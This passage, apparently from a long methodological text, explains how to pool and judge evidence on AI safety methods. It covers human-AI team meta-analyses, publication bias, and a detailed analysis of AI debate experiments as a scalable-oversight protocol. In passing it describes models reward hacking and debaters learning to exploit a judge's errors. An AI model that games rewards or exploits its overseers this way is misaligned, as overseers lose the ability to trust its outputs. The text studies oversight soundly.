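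Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations when people and AI perform about equally well, because chance inflates the higher of two similar averages, which sets the baseline too high.

Heterogeneity accounted for 97.7% of the variation in the comparison with the better performer, so the mean of −0.23 describes few of the experiments. The reviewers looked for *moderators*, study characteristics that go with larger or smaller effects, and found that relative ability was the strongest. The combination beat both people and the AI system by 0.46 when people were better than the AI system, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 when the AI system was better.

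Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying bird images, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. If so, that is discouraging for the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, though an overseer may still be worth having to catch rare, serious errors that hardly affect average accuracy.

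The results also varied by type of task and by year. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on creating content, but the gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and its interval included zero. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems in tasks that people find hard to check, notes that the review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23.

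Those experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later reviewed only generative systems in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Only 54 experiments measured the AI system alone, so the second figure comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the evidence.

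Language-model agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new review. An agent built on another company's model rechecked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full texts, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers call their own manual checks a "sanity check" and want larger, independent audits. The two reviews have few studies in common, so their agreement is reassuring about the studies. It is less reassuring about the method, because the same three people designed both reviews.

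The reviews differ on whether it helps when an AI system explains its advice. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 review found that they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the team did not correct for the many comparisons it made. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the 2024 result. They recoded the 74 papers in that review by whether participants learned the correct answer after each case.

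With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better performer by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). With both, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. An average over all the studies with explanations would combine a loss with a possible gain. The evidence for the gain is weak. It comes from 24 effect sizes, and no experiment in the collection varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

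### Results that nobody published

Publication bias can be severe enough to produce the four favourable studies in the invented example. Suppose the method raises the odds of failure in every study by as much as in study 5. About 28% of studies with 50 prompts per arm would still favour the method by chance, so 14 such studies would yield about four favourable results. If the other ten teams did not publish, a reviewer would find something very like the table above. Pooling would reduce the resulting error only because study 5, which was large and unfavourable, was published.

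Reviewers use a *funnel plot* to look for missing studies. It graphs each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the pooled effect, and large ones should lie close to it. If unfavourable small studies are missing, the plot is lopsided. *Egger's test* checks for this by estimating whether effects grow with the standard error.

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant asymmetry in the comparison with the better performer (P = 0.44). They argued that publication bias was unlikely to explain an average loss, because researchers would be more inclined to publish gains. Egger's test did indicate asymmetry in the comparison with people alone (P = 0.002), so the true gain may be smaller than 0.64. They did not correct this estimate because corrections can overshoot.

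One common correction, *trim-and-fill*, estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the funnel and adds mirror images of studies from the other side. In *AutoAnalysis*, Egger's test again showed that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone (P < 0.001), but trim-and-fill added no studies, so the estimate didn't change. The researchers say this doesn't remove the concern that studies are missing. Asymmetry doesn't prove that they are, though, since small experiments might use easier tasks or more motivated participants.

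A reviewer can instead use a *selection model*, which treats the chance of publication as dependent on the result, often on whether it is statistically significant, and estimates how strong that dependence is. If favourable significant results were five times as likely to be published as others, the reviewer could correct for this by giving each of the other results five times its usual weight. But the ratio is unknown, and estimating it reliably takes many studies.

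Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, assume the worst instead of estimating the ratio. They treat every significant result in the expected direction as published only because it was significant, discard those results, and pool the rest. This gives a very conservative estimate, provided that selection depends on significance. In the invented example, the missing studies stayed unpublished because of their direction, and none of the four favourable studies is significant. The reviewer would therefore discard none of them, and the pooled estimate would not change.

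### Comparing meta-analyses with large replications

A better check is to compare pooled results with those of large studies whose publication did not depend on the outcome. Psychology has many such studies, in which several laboratories run the same experiment and usually register the analysis in advance. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, matched such replications with meta-analyses of the same 15 effects. Lewis and colleagues report that the pooled estimates were on average about three times as large as those from the replications. Even after correction for publication bias, the pooled estimates were considerably larger, and Kvarven and colleagues concluded that the corrections do not fully work.

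Lewis and colleagues object that this conclusion assumes publication bias caused the whole gap. They applied a worst-case analysis, which removes every favourable significant result, to the 13 meta-analyses whose estimates had exceeded the replication's and for which the analysis was possible. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but in 62% of cases the meta-analysis estimate was still larger than the replication's. They also found that effects which were larger in the meta-analyses tended to be larger in the replications (a correlation of 0.72), which suggests the published studies had some value.

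Their preferred explanations involve real differences between the experiments. A laboratory working alone can fit its materials to the local population, whereas a joint replication usually standardises them. One replication tested whether imagining a conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to have one. Of its 35 sites, 34 used Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries with different levels of prejudice.

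*Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* covers 68 meta-analyses of results from joint replications and reports limited variation when only the participants and settings changed slightly. This weakens the idea that effects are very sensitive to who takes part and where. But the laboratories in each project shared their materials, so the finding can't rule out that the materials influence the results.

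The cause of the gap is still unsettled, and the evidence comes from psychology, much of it social psychology. Even so, a regulator should be wary of a pooled effect built from small published studies of a safety method, because it might still be far too large after the standard corrections. One large test with a published plan would be a useful check, especially if the team has committed to releasing the result whatever it is.

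### Results that share a model or a benchmark

The pooling formulas treat every effect as a separate piece of evidence. Papers on safety methods often report several results from one model, one benchmark or one control run, and an error in what they share affects them all. If *m* equally precise results have a correlation of ρ with one another, then

standard error of their mean = standard error of one result × √[(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m]

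Suppose a team compares ten versions of a method with the same control run, using the same number of prompts in every arm. Sharing the control gives the ten comparisons a correlation of about 0.5. The standard error of their mean is therefore 0.74 times that of a single comparison, which makes the estimate of the average effect less precise than one from two independent results. With ten independent results, the standard error would be 0.32 times that of a single comparison. A reviewer who treated the results as independent would report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

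Vaccaro and colleagues handled this with a *three-level model*, which separates sampling error, variation between results from the same experiment, and variation between experiments. Their standard errors also allowed for overlapping samples within an experiment. They treated experiments in the same paper as independent because each had recruited different people. Grouping results by paper instead barely changed the pooled effect size in the 2024 review (−0.22 rather than −0.23).

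The case for grouping results by paper is weaker for tests of language models. Unconnected teams often test the same model on the same benchmark, so a quirk of either could affect the results of 20 papers, and grouping by paper would not account for this. A reviewer would also need to allow for shared models and benchmarks. If most of the studies used one or two models, no adjustment could show how the method works on others.

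### Outcomes that do not match

Deeks and colleagues respond to the common criticism that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges by saying that this is acceptable for a question about fruit. Reviewers may reasonably combine trials of different drugs to estimate the average effect of their class, but Cochrane requires the studies to be similar enough for the average to be meaningful. An average of the various quantities that papers call an alignment tax would not meet that requirement.

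Dividing each result by a standard deviation puts all the results on one scale but does not make them equivalent. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, and caution that equal standardised gains may not be equally valuable in practice. The standardised effect also depends on how much people's scores vary. A tool that raises accuracy by five points has an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation of people's scores is ten points, but 0.25 if it is 20.

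Odds ratios avoid that problem but need converting to absolute differences. The common-effect estimate of 1.24 means 2.2 extra failures per 100 prompts if the model fails on 10% of prompts without the method, and 3.7 extra if it fails on 20%. Deeks and colleagues generally recommend pooling ratios, which tend to vary less between studies than absolute differences, and then converting the result to an absolute difference at a stated baseline risk.

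Pooling also preserves errors that the studies share. A random-effects estimate is correct on average only if the biases in different studies cancel out, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely. If every team used an automatic judge that missed polite but dangerous answers, adding studies would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

### Averages and worst cases

An average can improve while the most important failures persist. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that documentation quality improved in their meta-analysis, but that factual error rates remained at about 26–36%, which undermined the gain. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues note that rare errors in radiology and bail decisions can have extremely serious consequences, and suggest measuring performance by the expected cost of each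 type of error.

Averages are even less informative when attacks are deliberate, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Suppose a safeguard limits nine types of attack to a 5% success rate, but a tenth succeeds 90% of the time. The average is 13.5%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth type can use only that one. A prediction interval may not reveal this either, because it describes how average effects vary across studies, and each study may already have averaged over its attacks. A reviewer should report the worst result for each safeguard next to the pooled one, along with how many attacks the testers tried, because a longer search tends to find a worse case.

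Rare failures cause a further problem. The variance formula above contains 1/a and 1/c, so it is undefined when a study has no failures in one arm. A study with no failures in either arm contributes nothing to a pooled odds ratio. When failures are rare, Deeks and colleagues favour *Peto's method*, which compares the observed number of failures in one arm with the number expected if the method made no difference, and adds up the differences across studies.

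Pooling with Peto's method would help with the flawed safeguard discussed earlier, which made severe failures ten times as common. From the ten teams' combined total of about ten severe failures with the safeguard and one without, the method would give an odds ratio of about 5.1, with an interval from 1.6 to 17, which is clear evidence of harm. But the estimate is only about half the true ratio of ten, because the method uses an approximation that works well only when effects are small.

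## Experiments on AI debate, counted and then measured

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Their central idea is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not answer the question alone may still recognise the better case. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can often question it.

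AI debate is a good case for comparing ways of summarising evidence because there are enough experiments to count and at least two are similar enough to pool.

### The experiments

Four early experiments, led by Parrish (2022), Michael (2023), Khan (2024) and Kenton (2024), tested older models and, in some cases, people in the role of the expert. The table gives their findings as later papers describe them.

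| Test on earlier models | Judges | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish (2022) | People | Reading comprehension | Short debates did not raise accuracy |
| Michael (2023) | People | Reading comprehension, with the text hidden from the judge | Debate beat consultancy |
| Khan (2024) | People and AI models | Reading comprehension, with the text hidden from the judge | Debate beat consultancy, and people reached up to 88% |
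| Kenton (2024) | AI models | Reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images | Debate beat consultancy, but did not consistently beat judges who answered directly when nothing was hidden |

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 deserve more weight because their models are closer to those people would now need to supervise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges marked claims about the disease as true or false, spent three rounds questioning either two debaters or one consultant (all versions of GPT-4o), and then answered again. The researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, so it was right about half the time.

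*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each person judged one question before and after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy.

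*Confirmation bias* tested something close to a one-turn debate. All 192 participants talked with an AI model about four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

The other two papers used only AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. The baseline was the same model defending its solution without a critic. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. It compared debate with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads each model's case but the models never respond to each other.

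| Experiment | Judges | Baseline | Sample | Accuracy with baseline | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people | Consultancy | 448 sessions of each kind | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 people | Consultancy | 80 and 92 people | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | Up to 200 sessions of each kind | 76.6% | 78.9% |
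| *Confirmation bias* | 192 people | Conversation with the model | 4 questions each | 69% | 73% |
| Elasky and colleagues | 5 AI models | One model defending its own answer | 976 coding and 120 logic problems | – | Between 0.2 points lower and 15.7 higher, on another scale |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2 AI models | Double consultancy | 620 questions | 57.0% | 49.2% |

### The count

A simple count by direction favours debate. Debate did better than the baseline in the table in four of the five recent papers and worse in one. (Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models and found higher scores in four.) The three early experiments that compared debate with consultancy also favoured debate, so the total is seven papers to one (sign test P = 0.07). Parrish's result has no clear direction in the later summaries, and counting it against debate would make the total seven to two (P = 0.18).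 The count leaves out several experiments in which researchers trained models to debate, and it may miss others.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, summarise the experiments by Michael, Khan and Kenton in the same way, reporting only that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. They do add that the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, a condition that a vote count would leave out.

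A vote count also doesn't show which comparison the reviewer chose, and the same paper could count for or against debate depending on that choice. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate after debates than after consultancy, so the table lists it as favoring debate. But it had been right 85.3% of the time before the debates, so reading them apparently made it less accurate. Carro and colleagues tested eight AI models as judges without giving them any prior beliefs. Compared with their first answers, two became more accurate after debate and six less accurate.

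Counting by significance would be no better. GPT-5.2's score as a judge rose significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4% (P = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not significant (P = 0.068). The count would include the gain but not the loss, even though the loss is larger.

### Measuring the effect on people

The differences and intervals from here on are new calculations from the published figures, not results that the researchers reported.

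In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy was 10.1 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. If each of the 896 sessions had involved a different person, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3.9 to 16.3 points. But the judges averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancy sessions each, and someone who judges one claim well is likely to judge the next one well. The earlier formula for correlated results accounts for this, with *m* as the number of judgements per judge and ρ as the correlation between any two of them.

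ρ cannot be calculated from the published percentages. If it were 0.1, the judges' true accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which seems plausible, and the interval would widen to between 2.1 and 18.1 points. The interval would include zero only if ρ were above about 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 points. The correction is probably too cautious, because most judges took part in both kinds of session, so differences in their ability would partly cancel out.

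Part of the 10.1-point gap in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy existed before either began. Judges were right 63.2% of the time before debates and 61.4% before consultancy, a difference of 1.8 points. Debate then raised accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 1.4, which accounts for the other 8.3.

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that people with mainstream beliefs benefited most. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points in that group and by 4.7 points among the sceptics, a difference that was not significant. But their test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive (P = 0.13). The evidence that debate helps in general is therefore stronger than the evidence that its benefit depends on a person's beliefs.

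In Carro and colleagues' main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people who read a debate. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Two other groups in the study also read debates alone and answered again, and their accuracy rose by less. They then discussed the question with other people or with AI models.

| Group | People | Before the debate | After the debate | Change in points |
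|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 |
| Later discussed with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 (4.8 to 15.6) |

The headline figure is therefore the largest of three estimates of the same effect. The first group also began with accuracy below chance, so it had more mistakes to correct. A reviewer who wants the effect of reading a debate should use the estimate from all 324 people, which is about 10 points.

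People who judged a debate reached a final accuracy of 58.6%, which is 9.9 points above the 48.8% that people reached with a consultant. Only 80 people had a consultant, so the interval for the difference is wide, from −2.3 to 22.1 points. Each person judged one debate or one consultancy session, so no correction for repeated judgements is necessary.

These two experiments share a type of judge and a baseline, so it is reasonable to pool them. Inverse-variance weighting gives debate an advantage over consultancy of 10.0 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 16.7. Using only Carro and colleagues' first group gives 9.8. However, two studies are too few to estimate reliably how much the effect varies. A prediction interval would run from −33 to 53 points, which is too wide to help a regulator predict the effect in a third setting.

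The experiments also differ in ways that the pooled figure does not show. In the COVID-19 study, judges could question the debaters. In the other study, judges could question the consultant but could only read a finished debate, so consultancy had the advantage of interaction.

Debate had another benefit that accuracy does not measure. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultants raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. Rahman and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a right one). Lower scores are better, and the score was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy.

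Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, which was not significantly above chance. They suggest that the benefit carries over, because accuracy was nearly the same as when people answered the debated question. But the interval for that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it is compatible with no carry-over.

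### When the judge is an AI model

When a study uses a single AI judge, all its judgements are repeated judgements by the same model, and results vary a great deal between models. The accuracy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. In the COVID-19 study, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 70.7% of the time with debate, 19 percentage points more than with consultancy.

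Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. Their AI judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so debate had little to add. In Khan's experiment the judge could not see the text, so the debaters could provide new information. This would explain some of the variation, but not why Gemma lost so much.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score significantly for three of the five pairs of models, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points, and hardly changed it for the other two (+1.4 and −0.2). The first 14.0-point gain fell to 7.3 points when they gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider 7.3 the safer estimate.

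In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. When the judge was gpt-oss-20B, a small model, the share of correct verdicts that showed independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer could test whether the critic is better than the unaided judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

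They also found that judges who saw only the critic's opening statement did as well as those who saw the rebuttals, so the exchange of arguments added almost nothing. Because the critic was free to agree with the solution, the method is closer to a second opinion than to the contest that Irving and his co-authors proposed. A reviewer who groups experiments together because they are all called "debate" is combining at least two methods.

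### What debate has to beat

The most common criticism of these experiments is that consultancy is too weak a baseline. When experimenters assign the consultant's answer at random, the consultant has to defend many answers it would not have given. Elasky and colleagues warn that this can make consultancy look artificially bad. Sudhir and colleagues (2025) also criticise consultancy as a benchmark, and propose measuring how strongly a method rewards honesty over deception.

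Rahman and colleagues' data show how much depends on this choice. Combining their subgroups, judges were right in 83.9% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37.4% when it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant is right with probability *q*, the expected accuracy of consultancy is

37.4% + 46.5q

With q at about 0.5, this calculation gives the published 60.0%. With q at 0.70, the result equals the 70.1% that judges reached with debate, and with q any higher, consultancy does better than debate. The calculation assumes that people would trust a more reliable consultant no more than they trusted this one. If they trusted it more, they would also be misled more often when it was wrong.

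The weak baseline is still worth using because oversight matters most when the AI system is wrong, and assigning answers at random produces many such cases. Judges did 33 points worse than their average with debate when the consultant was wrong, and 14 points better when the consultant was right.

In *open consultancy*, the model chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, thinks it is a strong baseline only if developers also train the model to be convincing. The model in *Confirmation bias* had no such training, but open consultancy was still hard to beat. People who read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, against 69% for those who only talked to the model. Assuming a ρ of 0.1 again, the interval for that difference is −3 to 11 points. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so accepting its answer would have worked at least as well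 as either method.

Reading both sides did help people on the questions that the model got wrong, which fits the COVID-19 results, but that comparison was not planned in advance. Reading both sides also came with worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329). Rahman and colleagues found the opposite in their comparison with ordinary consultancy.

Double consultancy is a harder test for debate because it gives the judge both sides and removes only the exchange between them. It was the strongest baseline in earlier work by Arnesen and colleagues (2024). In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, debate did worse than double consultancy in eight of 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of experts. The published averages give each combination equal weight. Weighting the combinations by number of questions gives 51.3% for debate and 57.8% for double consultancy, a deficit of 6.4 points. The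 interval for this deficit is 0.9 to 12.0 points if each question is counted once, even though two judges answered it.

The average again obscures differences between question sets. Debate was about one point better than double consultancy on GPQA but 17 points worse on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets. Judges seem to have had the most trouble following the exchange on the hardest questions, where they most needed help.

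The debate in this experiment left judges with two candidate answers, one of them certain to be right. They chose correctly 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would have. Debate looks much better when compared with the unaided judge, who was right only 19.6% of the time, but that judge had to choose from every option. Always believing the stronger expert would have given 64.8% accuracy, although a real overseer might not know which expert was stronger.

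| Baseline | Effect of debate with people as judges | Effect of debate with AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own first answer | +8.8 points (4.7 to 12.9), pooled from two studies | 2 of 8 models improved in one study, all 12 combinations in another |
| Consultant with an assigned answer | +10.0 (3.3 to 16.7), pooled from two studies | +2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, +19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Model that chooses its own answer | +4 (−3 to 11) | −0.2 to +15.7 points of macro-F1 |
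| Double consultancy | – | −6.4 (−12.0 to −0.9) |
| Accepting the (stronger) model's answer | −2 | −13.5 |

The figure for people's own first answers combines the 324 readers with the 448 debate sessions on COVID-19, after the same correction for repeated judgements. It has no control group. But people who used a consultant did not improve, so answering a second time probably doesn't explain the gain.

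The summary "debate works" would be correct for human judges when the comparison is with the first two baselines, but misleading for AI judges with the last two. The seven-to-one count doesn't show this difference because most of its votes come from comparisons with a single consultant. The most relevant baseline for our regulator is what people would otherwise do, which is usually to ask one AI system that chooses its own answer.

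### The safety case sketch

Irving also co-wrote the best-known argument for relying on debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), with Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton. The paper outlines an argument that training an AI system through debate could make it honest enough to use safely. Irving co-invented the method, so he has reviewer allegiance as defined earlier. That is a reason to check the argument against the experiments, but it does not show that the argument is distorted.

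As Elasky and colleagues describe it, the sketch's argument holds only if debate supplies a reward signal that developers can trust and if certain assumptions about *exploration*, *convergence* and *obfuscated arguments* are met. Exploration concerns whether training tries a wide enough range of behaviour, and convergence concerns whether training settles on the strategy that the theory predicts. An obfuscated argument persuades the judge but is too hard to check, so an honest opponent cannot point to the flaw. Debate could fail in any of these three areas, and the sketch is open about that. The paper on *Confirmation bias* also cites the sketch as one of the few works on AI oversight to discuss biased human judges.

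The experiments provide limited support for the first requirement. People who judged debates were still wrong about 30% of the time in one study and 41% in the other. Some AI judges did much better, but mostly on questions they could already answer. Training can tolerate random errors, but the model may learn to exploit systematic ones.

None of the five recent papers tests the assumptions about training, because none used debate to train a model. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results describe typical debates rather than the worst that a dishonest system could produce. They mention two studies from 2026 that did involve training. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells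 and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.

The clearest misdescription of the evidence is by Jiang and colleagues, who cite the sketch as one of three sources of "positive empirical results" for debate. The sketch makes a conditional argument for debate but does not test it, so Carro and colleagues correctly list it with the theoretical work. A reviewer who counted the citations in Jiang and colleagues' paper would record the sketch as a favourable vote.

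Jiang and colleagues also write that interactive methods "generally outperform" double consultancy. That is true of the method they invented, which did better in nine of 12 combinations, but debate did better in only four. Their wording makes debate, the rival to their method, look stronger than it does in their own table. Based on allegiance alone, we would expect them to understate debate's results.

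## Where a reviewer's commitment enters a review

A reviewer makes many choices throughout a review, and often more than one option is reasonable. The reviewer's commitment to a method can therefore change the review's conclusion even if every statement in it is true. The experiments on AI debate show how this could happen.

### From question to conclusion

Suppose a reviewer who believes in debate wants to summarise the five papers from 2025 and 2026. She first chooses which question to ask. If she asks whether debate helps people more than a consultant with an assigned answer does, the pooled advantage is 10 points. If she asks whether debate helps more than a model that chooses its own answer, the only estimate for people is 4 points, and its interval includes zero. She can defend the first question because it covers many cases in which the AI system is wrong.

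She then searches for papers with "debate" in the main title. This quickly finds three of the five, all favourable. It misses *Confirmation bias*, which was also favourable, and the paper by Jiang and colleagues, which was not. Unfavourable results often appear in papers like theirs, where the method under review is only one row in a table of baselines.

Even if she finds all five papers, she may decide to include only experiments with human judges, because people will be responsible for overseeing AI systems. That excludes the 6.4-point deficit against double consultancy and the results in which AI judges became less accurate after a debate. She also has to choose whether to record the gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment as 16.3 points, from the group they treated as their main result, or 10.2 points, from all three groups that read a debate. Most reviewers would consider it normal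 to use the main result.

If she does include Jiang and colleagues' experiment, she might mark it down because nobody had trained its models to debate. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the other four papers too. A reader who sees the criticism applied to only one study will assume the others don't have the problem.

The papers report their results on different scales, so she counts how many results point each way instead of pooling them. Finally, in her conclusion, she could truthfully write either that people were more accurate with debate in all three recent experiments that tested people, or that in the two largest comparisons of debate with a consultant, people who judged debates were still wrong 30% and 42% of the time.

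A sceptic could choose differently at each of these seven steps and conclude, in an equally defensible review, that debate is of little use. With two options at each step, there are 128 possible reviews of the same five papers.

Small preferences can also compound. If the evidence is evenly divided and a reviewer gives favourable studies 10% more weight than unfavourable ones at each of five steps, the favourable studies end up with 1.1⁵, or 1.61, times the weight of the others, which is 62% of the total. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by an alignment researcher who used to study bias in intelligence analysis, makes a similar argument about individual thinking. It puts the typical bias at roughly 10% in judging evidence and up to about 10% in remembering it. The bias in choosing what to read seems to be larger: in one meta-analysis the essay cites,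 the odds of picking material that agreed with a person's views were 1.92 times the odds of picking material that didn't. These figures come mainly from short laboratory tasks, so they are only a rough guide to months of work on a review.

### Judging the same study differently

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports a psychology experiment on whether people's beliefs affect how they rate a study's quality. The participants were 48 undergraduates, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared them across states, and the experimenters varied which design went with which result. The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study,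 on a scale from −8 to 8.

| Study | Rating by supporters | Rating by opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Found that capital punishment deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Found that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, reproduce these figures and describe the procedure. The students first saw only a study's result, and both groups said they had moved towards it. Opponents of capital punishment reported a shift of 0.4 points in its favour after seeing the result that supported it. They then read about the study's methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies, and reported a shift of 0.9 points against capital punishment. The details had given them reasons to reject the result. This is a concern for reviews because reviewers are supposed to read such details.

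*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) helps explain how a reviewer can be biased without being dishonest. In its experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. The flaws that such a reviewer finds may all be real, but her review is still biased because she searches less hard for flaws in the studies she agrees with.

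Lord and colleagues also made a more famous claim, that mixed evidence drives people further apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they were 1.5 points more in favour and opponents said they were 1.7 points more against. This claim has held up less well. Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online with 118 people and got similar results, but argue that it lacked a control group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence on each side, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise found that genuine polarisation occurred, but infrequently. The biased ratings of quality did replicate, and they matter more for a review because they can affect which studies a reviewer includes or emphasises.

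Scientists show the same tendency. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993), advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs, and the effect was larger among those with stronger beliefs.

*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes Koehler's second study, in which he sent a report of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied. Koehler varied the experiment's result and the quality of its methods, including the randomisation and the separation of the "sender" from the "receiver". Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results matched their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally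 significant (P < 0.10). Because response rates were low, the respondents may have held stronger views than their colleagues.

In both studies, beliefs influenced general judgements, such as overall quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. A reviewer who gives each study a single grade is therefore probably more prone to bias than one who answers a list of narrow questions.

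Other experiments have also found that experts' beliefs affect how they judge research. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical views. Doebel and Hassani (2023) reported in a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, that beliefs affected psychological scientists' ratings of hypothetical studies more than they affected undergraduates' ratings, so expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection against this bias.

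### When suspicion is reasonable

It can be rational to distrust a surprising result. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that attitudes can polarise even when people evaluate evidence without bias. A simple calculation shows why a fair-minded reviewer might rate studies differently depending on their results, and why this can still mislead readers.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a safety method works. Half of all studies are sound and always find the truth, while the other half are flawed and come out either way with equal probability. If she knows nothing about a study except its result, the probability that it is sound is

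favourable result: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%

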